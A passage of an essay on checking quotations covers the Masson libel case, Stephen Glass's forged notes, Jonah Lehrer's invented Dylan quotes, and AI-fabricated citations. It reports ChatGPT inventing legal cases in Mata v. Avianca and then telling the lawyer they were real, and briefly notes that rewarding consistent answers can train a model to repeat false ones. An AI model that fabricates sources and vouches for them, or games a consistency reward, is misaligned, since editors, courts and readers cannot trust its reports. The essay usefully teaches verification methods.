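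They agreed that he had asked for some corrections. He wanted his first wife described as a Polish Jew, not a Pole, and he said his grandfather came from Bukhara, not Bessarabia. Franklin entered the change about his wife on a proof. On another version of the proofs, somebody wrote "Where did this come from?" beside it. The editor, Gardner Botsford, who was also Malcolm's husband, removed the change. He testified that it seemed redundant because the article placed her in the Warsaw ghetto. Kozinski (1992) wrote in *Masson v. the New Yorker Magazine, Inc*, the appeals court opinion that sent the magazine to trial, that Masson had said he wanted the distinction made very carefully because she had suffered from Polish antisemitism as a child.

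The magazine came closer to checking the wording of a quote about the Freud house in London. Malcolm quoted Masson as saying that he would have made it a center of scholarship but also "a place of sex, women, fun". The magazine's libel lawyer suggested cutting the phrase, and Botsford told him it was on tape. Botsford then asked Malcolm, who said it wasn't on tape but was in her notes, and he found it there. "Reporter's notes are as valid as tape," he testified. But the notes were typed, and Malcolm said she had thrown away the handwritten originals.

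On tape, Masson talked about opening up the house so that "the sun would come in and there would be people". Malcolm's typed draft had the sun pouring in and added "parties and laughter and fun". She then crossed out that sentence and wrote the one about sex and women above it by hand. Malcolm maintained that Masson said the disputed words at an unrecorded breakfast in New York in May 1983. If he did, she spliced two conversations, but if he didn't, she altered a real remark and then added an invented one, much as a language model might when it polishes a text repeatedly.

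Lynch saw no evidence that anyone at the magazine had compared the quotes with the tapes after Franklin's call. Kozinski didn't think the magazine needed to listen to all 40 hours of tape. A spot check of several disputed quotes would have been enough to dismiss Masson's complaints or to show that someone had to look further.

Knopf published the profile as a book in 1984, knowing that Masson had complained. Kozinski dismissed the case against Knopf because the publisher was entitled to rely on the magazine's "fabled fact-checking department". The department had relied on Malcolm for the wording, and both the magazine and Knopf stood behind the quotes without having listened to the tapes.

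### Composites

Some of this was magazine policy, or at least custom. The lawyers asked William Shawn, The New Yorker's editor from 1952 to 1987, about joining partial quotes from different contexts into one. He replied that it was "an acceptable literary practice" if the writer did it for coherence or literary reasons and didn't distort what the person was saying. The writer Nicholas Pileggi, an expert witness, called this "compression" and said it was accepted in journalism. A reader who takes the quotation marks literally would call the result a spliced quote.

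The same tolerance extended to scenes. In June 1984, The Wall Street Journal reported that Alastair Reid had for years used composites in his New Yorker articles, merging real people, places or events into ones that never existed. In a 1961 letter from Spain, he had described people in a bar jeering at a televised speech by the dictator Francisco Franco. The bar had already closed, and Reid had watched the speech in a private house. A checker in New York could have confirmed that Franco gave the speech, but would have had to take Reid's word for the bar scene.

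Compressing an interview is risky even if every quoted sentence is real, because a sentence can lose the context that qualified it. In Malcolm's article, a boastful telephone monologue by Masson ends with "Analysis stands or falls with me now." Masson did say this, but in a taped interview. When Malcolm told him it was a grandiose thing to say, he replied that it had nothing to do with him, only with the things he had discovered. The article left out this exchange.

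### The rule on altered quotes

Masson accepted that he was a public figure, so American law required him to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that Malcolm had published a damaging falsehood either knowingly or with reckless disregard for whether it was true. Lawyers call this state of mind "actual malice", although it has nothing to do with spite. Reckless disregard means publishing despite serious doubts about the truth, so carelessness isn't enough.

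The lower courts had dismissed the suit before trial, so the U.S. Supreme Court didn't decide what Masson had really said. It assumed that his denials were true wherever the tapes didn't contradict them, and asked whether a jury could then find in his favor. The answer depended on what makes a quote false. Masson argued that a writer who knowingly changes a quote, except to correct grammar or syntax, publishes a knowing falsehood. The appeals court had instead protected any altered quote that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said.

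Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, rejected both positions. Masson's rule, he wrote, would endanger ordinary journalism, because reporters who work from handwritten notes reconstruct sentences, and even those with a tape have to add punctuation and tidy up rambling speech. He also saw no workable way for a court to separate tidying up from other changes without asking what the words mean to a reader. But he thought the appeals court's rule would let journalists put words in people's mouths. By using quotation marks, a writer tells readers that they are getting the speaker's statement, not the writer's interpretation of it.

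Kennedy settled on meaning. A deliberate alteration counts as knowing falsity only if it "results in a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". He then compared six passages with the tapes:

| Passage in the article | Closest words on tape | Could a jury find a material change? | Second jury, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Intellectual gigolo" | He was "much too junior" for senior analysts "to be caught dead with" | Yes | Not proved false |
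| "Sex, women, fun" | The library "alone is priceless"; elsewhere, talk of "great parties" | Yes, though a closer question | Not proved false |
| "It sounded better" | He "just liked it" | No | Not at issue |
| "I don't know why I put it in" | "I really believe it" | Yes | Not defamatory |
| "The greatest analyst who ever lived" | "It's me alone" | Yes | Not proved false |
| "He had the wrong man" | The same exchange, with more of the other man's reasons | Yes | No knowing or reckless falsehood |

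In the article, Masson says that his grandfather changed the family name from Moussaieff to Masson in Paris, and that he took Moussaieff as a middle name in 1975 because "it sounded better". On tape, he gives a much longer explanation. His grandfather had changed the name to hide that he was Jewish. Masson took back Moussaieff as his last name, partly as a return to his roots, but his wife complained that nobody could spell or pronounce it, so he made it his middle name. He also said that he "just liked it".

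The Court found the difference immaterial because the article conveyed the gist, that Masson had adopted the abandoned family name as his middle name. A magazine checker should be less satisfied, because the phrase "it sounded better" isn't on the tape, and without the family history a decision about Jewish identity looks like a matter of taste. The same passage calls the grandfather Bessarabian, which Masson had disputed in his call with Franklin. None of this would necessarily damage Masson's reputation, so it didn't concern the Court.

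By contrast, the quotation "I don't know why I put it in" changed the meaning of what Masson said. He had ended his 1981 lecture by calling psychoanalysis sterile. In the article, he says that he "tacked on" the remark at the last minute, that it was "totally gratuitous", and that he doesn't know why he included it. The tape supports much of this. He agreed there that the sentence was possibly a gratuitously offensive way to end a talk to analysts, and he described adding it after noticing how mild the rest of the paper was. But when Malcolm asked about the circumstances, he said that the remark was true and that he had felt he must say one thing he really believed, even though nobody would like it.

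Both versions include the timing, the remark and even the word "gratuitous", but the article omits his reason and portrays him as a scholar who insults people without knowing why, rather than one who offends an audience out of conviction. The Court concluded that this difference was material and could conceivably injure a scholar's reputation.

The "wrong man" passage shows that a writer can change a quotation's meaning just by cutting words. Kurt Eissler, the head of the archives, had urged Masson to keep quiet about his dismissal. In the article, Eissler says that silence would be "the honorable thing to do", and Masson comments that "he had the wrong man". On tape, Eissler also says that Masson would save face and might get his job back in a few years. Masson was turning down an inducement as well as an appeal to honor, but Malcolm's cut made him sound like someone who simply wouldn't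 do the honorable thing. Kennedy noted that even an exact quotation can mislead out of context. A test based on meaning can therefore catch errors that a word-by-word comparison would miss, though it also lets through changes that the comparison would find.

Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, wanted a stricter rule. He wrote that a reporter who puts words in quotation marks, knowing the speaker didn't use them, has already published a knowing falsehood. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much." A reporter whose notes are incomplete and who isn't sure of the words can leave off the quotation marks, he argued. The majority never really answered this argument as a matter of journalism. Its better reply was that libel law exists to compensate people for damage to their reputations, and an altered quote that means the same thing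 does no such damage.

### Two juries

At the first trial, in 1993, the jury found all five remaining quotes false and defamatory. It found that Malcolm had published two of them, "sex, women, fun" and "wrong man", knowing they were false or recklessly ignoring the possibility. But the jurors couldn't agree on damages, so Lynch ordered a new trial against her. The jury cleared the magazine, finding that Malcolm was an independent contractor and that the magazine itself had not published "sex, women, fun" with that knowledge or recklessness. The parties had already agreed that the magazine wasn't liable for "wrong man", because Malcolm made that cut before submitting the manuscript.

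On 2 November 1994, a second jury found for Malcolm on all five quotes. The findings in the table come from *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine Inc* (Alarcon, 1996), which upheld the result on appeal. They match *Jury finds New Yorker writer acted without actual malice* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1994), which says the jury found two quotes false and one of them defamatory.

For three of the quotes, the jury decided only that Masson hadn't proved them false, so the verdict doesn't establish that he said everything Malcolm attributed to him. The two juries disagreed about whether he had proved them false, which isn't surprising given that the main evidence was Malcolm's typed notes and Masson's denial. In 1995, after both trials had ended, Malcolm said that a lost notebook containing three of the disputed quotes had turned up.

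### What the law leaves to editors

The legal rule is too weak to serve as a standard for checking quotes. White gave the example of a writer who reports that Masson said he wore contact lenses, when Masson had said nothing about his eyes. White would have had the judge dismiss a case over this invented quote because it harms no one's reputation, but a checker would have to remove it.

A libel suit over the quotes in the Ars Technica article would probably fail for a similar reason, since they matched Shambaugh's views. Lisa Feldman Barrett might have a stronger case, because Rosenbaum's book attributes to her a description of emotions that she rejects, and the Court accepted that misstating a scholar's position can be damaging. But if a court treated her as a public figure, she would also have to prove that Rosenbaum knew the quote was false or seriously doubted it. She could not prove that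 if Rosenbaum trusted the chatbot completely.

The law may even discourage checking. A publisher has no duty to investigate an article that it has no reason to doubt. But Kozinski wrote that if it does investigate and finds obvious reasons for doubt, it must act reasonably to resolve them. He acknowledged that this puts magazines with checkers at a disadvantage compared with supermarket tabloids. He argued that readers are more likely to trust every word in a magazine known for its checking, so a false quote there can do more harm. That seems right, but the rule still means that a publisher takes on a legal risk if it pays for checking and then ignores the results.

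### The new policy on notes

When Lynch dismissed the case against the magazine, its lawyer James Wagstaffe called the ruling "clearly an endorsement of the New Yorker's practices", the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. But after the case, Canby said, the department began to insist that writers hand in their notes, tapes and transcripts with their other sources. For the first time, checkers could routinely compare a quote with a record of the conversation. They continued to call the speakers without reading out the quotes.

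The magazine considered requiring tape recorders but decided against it because it didn't want to put writers in a "methodological straitjacket". As a result, checkers received everything from clean typed pages to illegible scrawls. Some notes were clearly second-generation copies. One longtime writer who disliked the policy turned in notebooks full of scribbles for several articles before giving up the protest.

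Even honest, legible notes are rarely a complete record of what someone said. Canby explained that a person taking notes by hand can't keep up with speech and has to write down the last answer while listening to the next one and thinking of another question, so the notes contain key words and fragments. Sometimes a source says the most important thing on the way to the car, after the reporter has put the notebook away, and the reporter has to write it down later from memory. Canby regarded this as legitimate reporting. He said that deciding whether a printed sentence is close enough to such notes "requires judgment and discretion", and that checkers learn it only with practice.

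Transcripts can be wrong too. The Columbia Journalism Review had to run a correction after publishing Canby's lecture, because a transcription error had changed "war" to "world".

For these reasons, Canby's department normally used the notes and also called the source. The notes give some evidence of the wording, and the source may reveal a mistake in them. The call also provides independent evidence, which the writer didn't create, supply or control. Neither notes nor a tape supplied by the writer is independent in this sense, although a tape is much harder to fake. Malcolm's editor found "sex, women, fun" in her notes because Malcolm had typed it there, but that didn't establish that Masson had said it. A dishonest writer can deliberately fake notes to support an invented quote, as Stephen Glass did at The New Republic.

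## Stephen Glass at The New Republic: when the author supplies the evidence

Stephen Glass forged his notes because he knew what the checkers at The New Republic, a Washington political weekly, would do with them. He joined the magazine in 1995 and worked as a checker before he became a star writer. Rosin (2014), a former colleague and close friend, writes in *Hello, My Name Is Stephen Glass, and I’m Sorry* that Glass had run the fact-checking department.

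Glass began by inventing single quotes. In a 60 Minutes interview recounted in CBS News' *Stephen Glass*, he remembered working on an article about some obscure legislation and thinking that one exact quote would make it perfect. He typed the quote, looked at it and let it stand. The earliest fabrication in the Supreme Court of California's *In re Glass* (2014), a ruling on whether he could become a lawyer, is from a June 1996 article in which an unnamed source supposedly compared a congressman to an elementary school "super hall monitor". Within two years, Glass was publishing whole articles about people and companies that didn't exist.

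### Notes as proof of reporting

The magazine's checkers compared quotes with the writer's notes and did not call the speakers. A blog post in The American Prospect said most places did this, and defended it on the same grounds as The New Yorker's refusal to read quotes back.

Comparing an article with the writer's notes shows whether the writer copied them correctly, but not whether the conversation they record took place. According to Poynter's look back at the case, people at The New Republic took notes as proof that the writer had done the work. Glass filled notebooks with interviews he never held and drew diagrams of meetings that never happened. Later he added business cards, newsletters and voice mailboxes.

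Joseph Landau, one of the checkers, testified that Glass had a superior reputation for accuracy in the department because his notes were so thorough. When Glass couldn't support a fact, he would promise to call the source and soon return with a confirmation and new material. Landau took this as a sign that the checking was working, but every confirmation came from Glass. The editor, Charles Lane, said in CBS News' *Writer Fabricated 27 of 41 Stories* that some of Glass's sources were supposedly so secretive that they had asked not to be called back.

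Inventing speakers also protected Glass after publication, because fictional people "don't write letters", as he put it. The magazine failed to use the outside evidence that real people sent in. After Glass described young conservatives drinking from the minibar at a Washington hotel, the chairman of the American Conservative Union wrote that the hotel had no minibars in its rooms. *Half Full of It* (Cox, 1998) quotes his letter, which The New Republic had received a year before the scandal. One call to the hotel would have settled the matter. A representative of the actor Alec Baldwin disputed another article, and Glass rejected the complaint in print. When one source challenged Glass's facts, Michael Kelly, who edited the magazine before Lane, wrote to accuse the source of lying and demand an apology.

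### How Forbes looked for Jukt Micronics

"Hack Heaven", in the 18 May 1998 issue, told the story of Ian Restil, a 15-year-old who broke into the databases of Jukt Micronics, a California software firm, and got a job protecting them. The article said that he had an agent who specialized in hackers, that Nevada was running radio ads against such deals, and that hackers had held a conference in Bethesda, Maryland.

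Adam Penenberg, who covered technology for Forbes's website, Forbes Digital Tool, at first assumed he had missed a good story. *Shattered Glass at The New Republic* (Robertson, 1998) describes how he and his colleagues tried to follow it up. None of his hacker contacts had heard of any of it, and a web search for Jukt Micronics found nothing. He then tried the places where a real California software company would leave a trace: the software publishers' trade association, the state tax board, the secretary of state's office and the phone listings for all 15 of the state's area codes. His colleagues called police and radio stations in Nevada about the radio spots, and the FBI and the Justice Department about two investigative centers that Glass had named. They found no sign of the company, the radio spots or the centers.

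Penenberg's team could do all this without seeing Glass's notes. Lane, after Forbes called him, began by asking Glass for everyone's contact details. The phone numbers Glass gave him led to voicemail greetings, some in seemingly altered voices, and emails to the hacker's address got strange replies. One number belonged to Glass's brother. Glass had also built a website for Jukt Micronics, on which the company complained about his article. This was clever, because the subject of an article usually has no reason to help the writer, so its complaint looks like independent evidence. But Lane noticed that the site was hosted on AOL's member pages, which was unlikely for a Silicon Valley company.

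Lane then made Glass take him to the conference venue. Glass picked a building in Bethesda that he had never entered, but he couldn't control what people there would say. Someone who worked there told them that no such conference had taken place.

### Was there a defense?

A month-long internal inquiry concluded that 27 of Glass's 41 articles for the magazine contained invented material, and that six were entirely or almost entirely made up. The count of 27 was probably too low, since Glass later testified that "all but a handful" of his articles, which the court counted as 42, contained fabrications. He listed four that Lane had never suspected.

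Lane told Robertson that "fact-checking is not a defense against a systematic deception of this kind." The New Republic made the same point in a note to readers. The Catholic magazine Commonweal thought the point was realistic but was unimpressed by the editors' other answers.

Lane was right about the checking his magazine did. If a writer forges the notes, reading them more carefully won't help. But a quick search for Jukt Micronics in California's company records would have stopped "Hack Heaven". The magazine Mother Jones ran similar searches on two groups from Glass's earlier articles, including the Union of Concerned Santas and Easter Bunnies. A spokeswoman for a Santa training school said the union was plausible only "if you're a nut," and Mother Jones found nothing in a news database, a reference book of associations or the phone listings.

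Forbes took from Tuesday to Sunday to expose the article, with several people helping, and Penenberg has complained about how many dead ends it takes to prove that something does not exist. A checker working before publication has an easier job, because they only need one good sign that the company exists and can hold the article until somebody finds it.

If each of the 41 articles named 12 people and organizations, and a checker spent ten minutes confirming each name from an outside source, the work would have taken 82 hours, or about two working weeks over three years. By comparison, the staff spent several weeks re-reporting everything Glass had written, marking phrase after phrase as true, untrue or impossible to confirm. The magazine also hired a private investigator and paid tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees.

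Lane's claim holds up better for anonymous speakers. No public record lists the source of the "hall monitor" quote or the "political operatives" whom Glass invented to insult Vernon Jordan, an adviser to President Clinton, in George magazine. An editor can demand the name, find the person without the writer's help and cut the quote if that fails. The magazine will lose some true quotes from frightened people this way, which is a much greater loss than ten minutes on the phone.

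Zengerle, the colleague who checked "Hack Heaven", told Poynter about another difficulty. Catching Glass would have meant accusing him of fraud in an office of 10 or 15 people. A magazine can reduce this difficulty by looking up every speaker in every article, so that checking a writer's sources doesn't amount to an accusation.

### Who controls the evidence

Lane called phone numbers that Glass gave him, while Penenberg looked up his own. Only Penenberg's calls could yield independent evidence, because Glass controlled who answered Lane's calls. Glass's thick notebooks made him seem more credible, but more evidence from the author, however detailed, doesn't make up for a lack of independent evidence.

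The same rule applies to a language model's evidence for its own text. If an editor asks a chatbot where a quote comes from, and it answers from memory with a title, a page number and the surrounding paragraph, that answer comes from the same weights as the quote, so it is no more independent than Glass's notes were. Glass also supplied a web address, so a link can be better evidence only if the editor opens it and someone else controls the page.

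### A lawyer asks ChatGPT

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer asked a chatbot to confirm its own output. Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed precedents for the argument that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for such a suit. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes how Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases with requests such as "show me more cases", and ChatGPT invented them. Schwartz put them in a court filing, with quotations. His colleague Peter LoDuca read the filing for style and signed it without looking up any of the cases.

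Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of the cited cases. The judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and he submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. Like Glass's newsletters, the excerpts were as false as the text they were meant to support. The supposed decision in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* came with a docket number and the names of three real judges, and it quoted earlier precedents, several of them also fictitious. Another decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as authority.

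Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". The program answered that it was, and that he could find it on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. In his May affidavit, Schwartz presented this answer as an assurance that had misled him. But in June he said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the case was fake, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith and sanctioned both lawyers and their firm.

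On the second account, Schwartz did learn something about ChatGPT from the answer, but only because he could compare it with what the court and the other side were telling him. He had already run a better test. He admitted that he had looked for *Varghese* himself and not found it, and he kept quiet. The clerk of the court that had supposedly decided the case later confirmed that the decision was not authentic. No party of that name had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010.

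### Questioning a model about its own references

If a model is asked directly whether a source is real, it can easily repeat its mistake, since "yes" is a likely continuation. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tried indirect questions. They had each model produce 1,000 titles of computing papers and books, then searched the web for every title. About 47% of GPT-4's titles didn't turn up. In separate conversations, they asked the model several times who had written each work. GPT-4 often named the correct authors for real works, but often gave different names each time for invented ones. The method resembles questioning a witness on separate days about details missing from the first statement.

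SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in the same year, extends this to ordinary prose. Their system has a model write a passage, then has it answer the same request 20 more times with some randomness, and scores each sentence of the first version by how well the other versions support it. They tried it on short biographies of 238 people by GPT-3, in which human annotators had judged 73% of the sentences at least partly inaccurate. They scored each method by its average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that deserve the flag, averaged over stricter and looser cutoffs. For inaccurate sentences, the best version reached 93%, against 73% for random flagging. For picking out accurate sentences, it reached 67%, against 27% for chance. So even after 20 retellings, a good score was a rather shaky reason to believe a sentence. (Some of the gap between 93%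 and 67% simply reflects how few accurate sentences there were to find.)

Chain-of-Verification, also from 2023, is a method by Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft, answers them, and then rewrites the draft. In the better versions, the model answers the questions without seeing the draft, because it tends to repeat the draft's mistakes when the draft is in its input. On requests for lists, such as politicians born in a given city, the share of correct names rose from 17% to 36%. The average number of wrong names per answer fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

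Developers have long since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are out of date, but the method's limits are less dated. In *Verify when Uncertain* (2025), Xue and colleagues found that existing ways of comparing a model's answers already came close to the best result such comparisons could give. Adding a second model as a verifier raised that limit. A second model provides a more independent check than asking the first one again, although two models trained on the same web pages can share the same errors.

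Models working without documents were still inventing references in 2026. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compares ten models and reports rates of invented citations from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two GPT-5 models also gave far fewer citations than the others for the same requests, which may partly explain their better scores. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, collected 17,443 citations from four somewhat older models and looked them up in two bibliographic databases. They could find at most 47.5% of any model's citations. When they required works from a certain range of years, the share they could find fell sharply, but the citations were as neatly formatted as before.

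*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) reports errors by field. When the small open model Qwen2.5-14B gave five references at a time, it got 39% of the titles right but only 9% of the author lists, and only 4% of the references were entirely correct. Authors were its weakest field, which fits Agrawal's choice of question. The researchers checked the references by searching an open catalogue of scholarly works, rather than by asking Qwen whether they were real. They gave unclear cases to a different model that had web access and had written none of the references. Annotators agreed with the resulting verdicts 93% of the time.

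The newest of these studies, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), tested models without web search and found an almost tenfold difference between them. When these models invented a reference, they generally made up a new one rather than reusing a fake already circulating in the literature. This helps consistency checks, which depend on a guess coming out differently each time.

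### Why agreement can't confirm a quote

A model can also produce a false quote by repeating an error it has learned, rather than by guessing. If thousands of web pages credit a saying to the wrong person, the model will name that person every time, because it has learned the error as thoroughly as it has learned real quotes.

Suppose an editor has 100 quotes from a model and asks it several times, in separate conversations, who said each one and where. Sixty are genuine and well known, 20 are guesses, and 20 are popular misquotations. Suppose the model answers consistently for 95% of the quotes that appeared often in its training data, genuine or not, and for 10% of its guesses.

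| Kind of quote | Total | Consistent answers | Inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine and well known | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Guess | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Popular misquotation | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 78 | 22 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why inconsistent answers are a good reason to suspect a quote, while consistent answers don't prove it genuine. Of the 22 quotes with inconsistent answers, 19 are false. Of the 78 with consistent answers, 21 are false too. More questions might get rid of the last two guesses, but 19 of the remaining 76 quotes would still be misquotations.

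Real quotes from obscure people cause the opposite error. Even if a model happened to get Mayor Reyes's remark about the library right, it would probably give a different date each time it was asked. A question about authors, like the citation checks on Rosenbaum's book, tests whether a source exists, not whether it contains the quoted sentence.

### A guesser and a liar

Glass would have passed a consistency check easily because he had written his story down. When Lane challenged him, he spent a night forging notes to match it and persuaded his brother to play a source. A liar who wants to get away with it keeps track of what he has said and adapts to whatever the checker does next.

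A model can invent a quote without trying to deceive anyone, and it usually has no earlier version of the story to stay consistent with. This makes it easier to catch than Glass, who built a fake website to support one of his stories. A model is unlikely to do that, and it will contradict itself in a second conversation. An editor can also check all of its quotes without insulting a colleague.

Training could remove part of this advantage. If a developer rewards a model whenever its repeated answers agree, the model can earn the reward by learning the facts, by abstaining, or by repeating one false answer. Consistent true and false answers earn the same reward unless something outside the model supplies the truth. It is therefore safer to use consistency to choose which quotes to look up first than to train models for it.

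### Does the speaker exist?

The American Prospect's post argued that checking whether the speakers exist matters more than checking quotes with them, because real people who are misquoted complain quickly. That was a fair reading of the Glass case, but it is too optimistic about AI-generated quotes, because people can't object to a quote they never see. Shambaugh complained at once, but the people Vandermeersch misquoted confirmed the problem only after a reporter found them.

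Still, it is one of the easiest checks, and models do invent speakers. In 2026, quotes appeared from nonexistent staff members of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. Unlike Jukt Micronics, the EFF is real, which makes a quote from its staff look more credible but also gives the checker somebody to ask. The EFF lists its staff on its website, and its press office can say whether a missing name belongs to a new employee, a former one or nobody. The checker should take the contact details from the EFF's site, not from the article or the chatbot. If the name is on the list, the checker still has to ask that person about the quote.

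## Jonah Lehrer's Bob Dylan quotes: tracing words to their first appearance

Bob Dylan rarely talks to the press, so a checker can't count on asking him whether he said something. In July 2012, when the journalist Michael Moynihan began to doubt several Dylan quotes in a bestselling book, he had to look for the words themselves.

The book was *Imagine: How Creativity Works*, by Jonah Lehrer, a 31-year-old science writer who had just joined The New Yorker's staff. Its first chapter uses Dylan's song "Like a Rolling Stone" to explain creativity. Moynihan bought the book while planning a blog post about journalists attacking Lehrer for reusing his own old articles. He told Poynter (2012) that a couple of things in the chapter seemed "a bit fishy", and that he grew more suspicious when he couldn't find the quotes in places that should have had them. Dylan's fans have collected almost everything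 he has said in public.

### Seven quotes

Moynihan asked Lehrer about seven quotes. Language Log's *Jonah Lehrer, Bob Dylan, and journalistic unquotations* reprints the tally from his exposé in the online magazine Tablet. He couldn't find three of the quotes anywhere in the form Lehrer gave them. Three others contained some of Dylan's real words, and Lehrer had taken the last one far out of context. Four of the seven went wrong in these ways:

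| Lehrer's version | Nearest real wording | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "God, I'm glad I'm not me", then "I'm glad I'm not that" | Dylan mutters the first sentence over a newspaper in the documentary *Dont Look Back* | Invented second sentence |
| "I just write them. There's no great message. Stop asking me to explain." | Dylan answers a Time reporter in the same film, but without the last sentence | Invented last sentence |
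| "… write that consciously. … What are you gonna do, chart it out?" | Remarks from two interviews, in 1976 and 1984 | Spliced |
| "It's just this sense that you got something to say" | None found | Apparently invented |

A checker who searched for the opening words of either film quote and stopped at the first match would have approved the quote. The invented ending of the second quote also supports Lehrer's argument that Dylan's brilliance is hard to explain. Lehrer presented the spliced quote as Dylan's account of writing "Like a Rolling Stone", but Dylan's 1984 remarks were about recording the song, and his 1976 remarks didn't specifically mention it.

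Zushi (2012) pointed out in *Jonah Lehrer's true lies* that Dylan had often denied that his songs carried a great message, and that Lehrer could have taken a quote from a real interview instead of inventing one.

### Lehrer's answers

Lehrer replied to Moynihan's first email the same day. According to *Proust wasn’t a neuroscientist. Neither was Jonah Lehrer* (Kachka, 2012), Lehrer named a source for only one quote, which he had taken out of context. The source was a book about the singer Marianne Faithfull. *"New Yorker" Writer Made Up Dylan Quotes* (Cohen, 2012) reports that he told Moynihan "Stop asking me to explain" came from a 1995 radio interview. Moynihan found that Dylan had given only one radio interview that year. It didn't contain another line that Lehrer had dated to 1995, about Dylan's songs not being about anybody.

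For other quotes, Lehrer cited unreleased footage from *No Direction Home*, Martin Scorsese's documentary about Dylan. He said Dylan's manager, Jeff Rosen, had given him access to it. *New Yorker Wunderkind Fabricates Himself Out of a Job* (Welch, 2012) reprints Moynihan's account of how the details changed. Lehrer first said that he had exchanged emails with Rosen, and later that his literary agent had. He also said that Dylan's management had approved the chapter but didn't want the book to mention its help.

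No search of published material could have disproved this story. Moynihan told Poynter that when someone offers sources that are very hard to check, "something is up". He reached Rosen directly, just as Penenberg had looked up phone numbers independently in the Glass case. Dylan's management had never heard of Lehrer and didn't recall showing him any footage. Lehrer then admitted he had made the story up.

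Lehrer resigned from The New Yorker on 30 July. In his statement, printed in full in CJR's *Lehrer resigns from The New Yorker* (2012), he conceded that some quotes didn't exist, some were unintentional misquotations and others improperly combined real remarks. According to Saylor Academy's *Jonah Lehrer*, he later said at a storytelling event that he had put in approximate versions of lines he knew, to make the text sound better, and then forgotten they were there. That could plausibly explain a slightly wrong film quote, and a language model quoting from memory makes similar mistakes. It's a less convincing explanation for the quotes with no known source.

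The linguist who wrote the Language Log post thought the resignation was odd. He had compared published quotes with recordings for years and often found serious differences, and he noted that Janet Malcolm had kept her job. One reader fairly replied that Lehrer had also lied about his sources. The linguist made a better point in the comments, that inventing quotes from one's own interviews is worse than misquoting Dylan because usually nobody else has a record of the interview.

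### Why the book got through

Publishers can't afford to fact-check most books, Kachka writes. Magazines had checked Lehrer's articles thoroughly, and nobody had found serious errors in them. Lehrer did much worse without checking, which looks like good evidence for it, but he may also have taken more care with his articles because he knew a magazine would ask for his sources.

One reviewer, Chotiner, did catch factual errors in the Dylan chapter weeks before the exposé. In *The Curse of Knowledge*, he pointed out, for example, that Dylan hadn't coined "juiced", which Billie Holiday had used in her autobiography. The publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, had been selling the book since March.

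After Moynihan's article, Lehrer's publisher stopped selling the e-book, halted shipments of the printed book, offered refunds and reviewed all three of his books. Moynihan meanwhile looked at the second book, *How We Decide*. He needed only a few hours and a few emails to find fake interviews, plagiarism and quotes he couldn't locate, according to Poynter's *Jonah Lehrer's publisher is reviewing all of his books*. The publisher withdrew that book too, in March 2013. It found no problems in the first, *Proust Was a Neuroscientist*, and kept it in print.

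One quote in *How We Decide* looked suspicious because Moynihan found an earlier source for it. Lehrer quoted Al Haynes, the pilot who crash-landed a United Airlines plane in Sioux City in 1989, as if from his own interview. *Publisher Pulls Jonah Lehrer's "How We Decide" From Stores* (Moynihan, 2013) compares the passage with a lecture that Haynes gave at NASA in 1991. Several sentences match almost word for word, including "it's a cinch we wouldn't have made it". Lehrer insisted that Haynes had told him the same thing in the same language 20 years later. He produced emails from their first contact, which showed that the two men had been in touch but not what Haynes had said. People do reuse their best lines, but they rarely repeat a whole paragraph in the same order.

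### How quotation researchers work

A few people trace famous sayings this way. Fred Shapiro, a Yale law librarian, edits *The New Yale Book of Quotations*, and Garson O'Toole (a pen name) runs the website Quote Investigator. They look for the earliest dated appearance of a saying, compare its variants, and ask whether the supposed speaker could have said it.

*Adage*, O'Toole's post to a mailing list for students of American English, traces the advice to verify one's quotations, listing versions by date with the person credited in each. A writer in a 1978 version reports that Martin Routh, an Oxford scholar who died in 1854, told people to check their references. That is weak evidence for Routh's exact words, so O'Toole also consulted older books, including an 1881 collection of anecdotes.

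The dates help because a saying can't come from someone who first used it after it was in print. In *Fantastic USA Today interview with Fred Shapiro* (2022), Shapiro credits another researcher, Barry Popik, with finding the "smoking gun" that disproved Francis Bellamy's authorship of the Pledge of Allegiance.

Nearly everyone attributes "Elementary, my dear Watson" to Sherlock Holmes. The phrase was in print by 1915, when P. G. Wodehouse gave it to a character in his novel *Psmith, Journalist*. That date doesn't rule out Holmes, because Arthur Conan Doyle had been publishing stories about him since 1887, so the researcher has to search those stories. Shapiro reports in *You can quote them* that the phrase appears in none of the four novels and 56 short stories.

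The closest variant is in "The Crooked Man", a story from 1893. Holmes calls his friend "my dear Watson", and a few sentences later he answers Watson's "Excellent!" with "Elementary". The famous line combines two phrases from this conversation, whether or not Wodehouse or anyone else took it from there.

Conan Doyle's Holmes exists only in the stories, so a researcher who has searched them all knows whether he said the line. Actors playing Holmes did say it in later films, which is presumably why so many people remember hearing it. Quotes from real people are harder to rule out, because nobody has a complete record of what they said.

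### Circular sourcing

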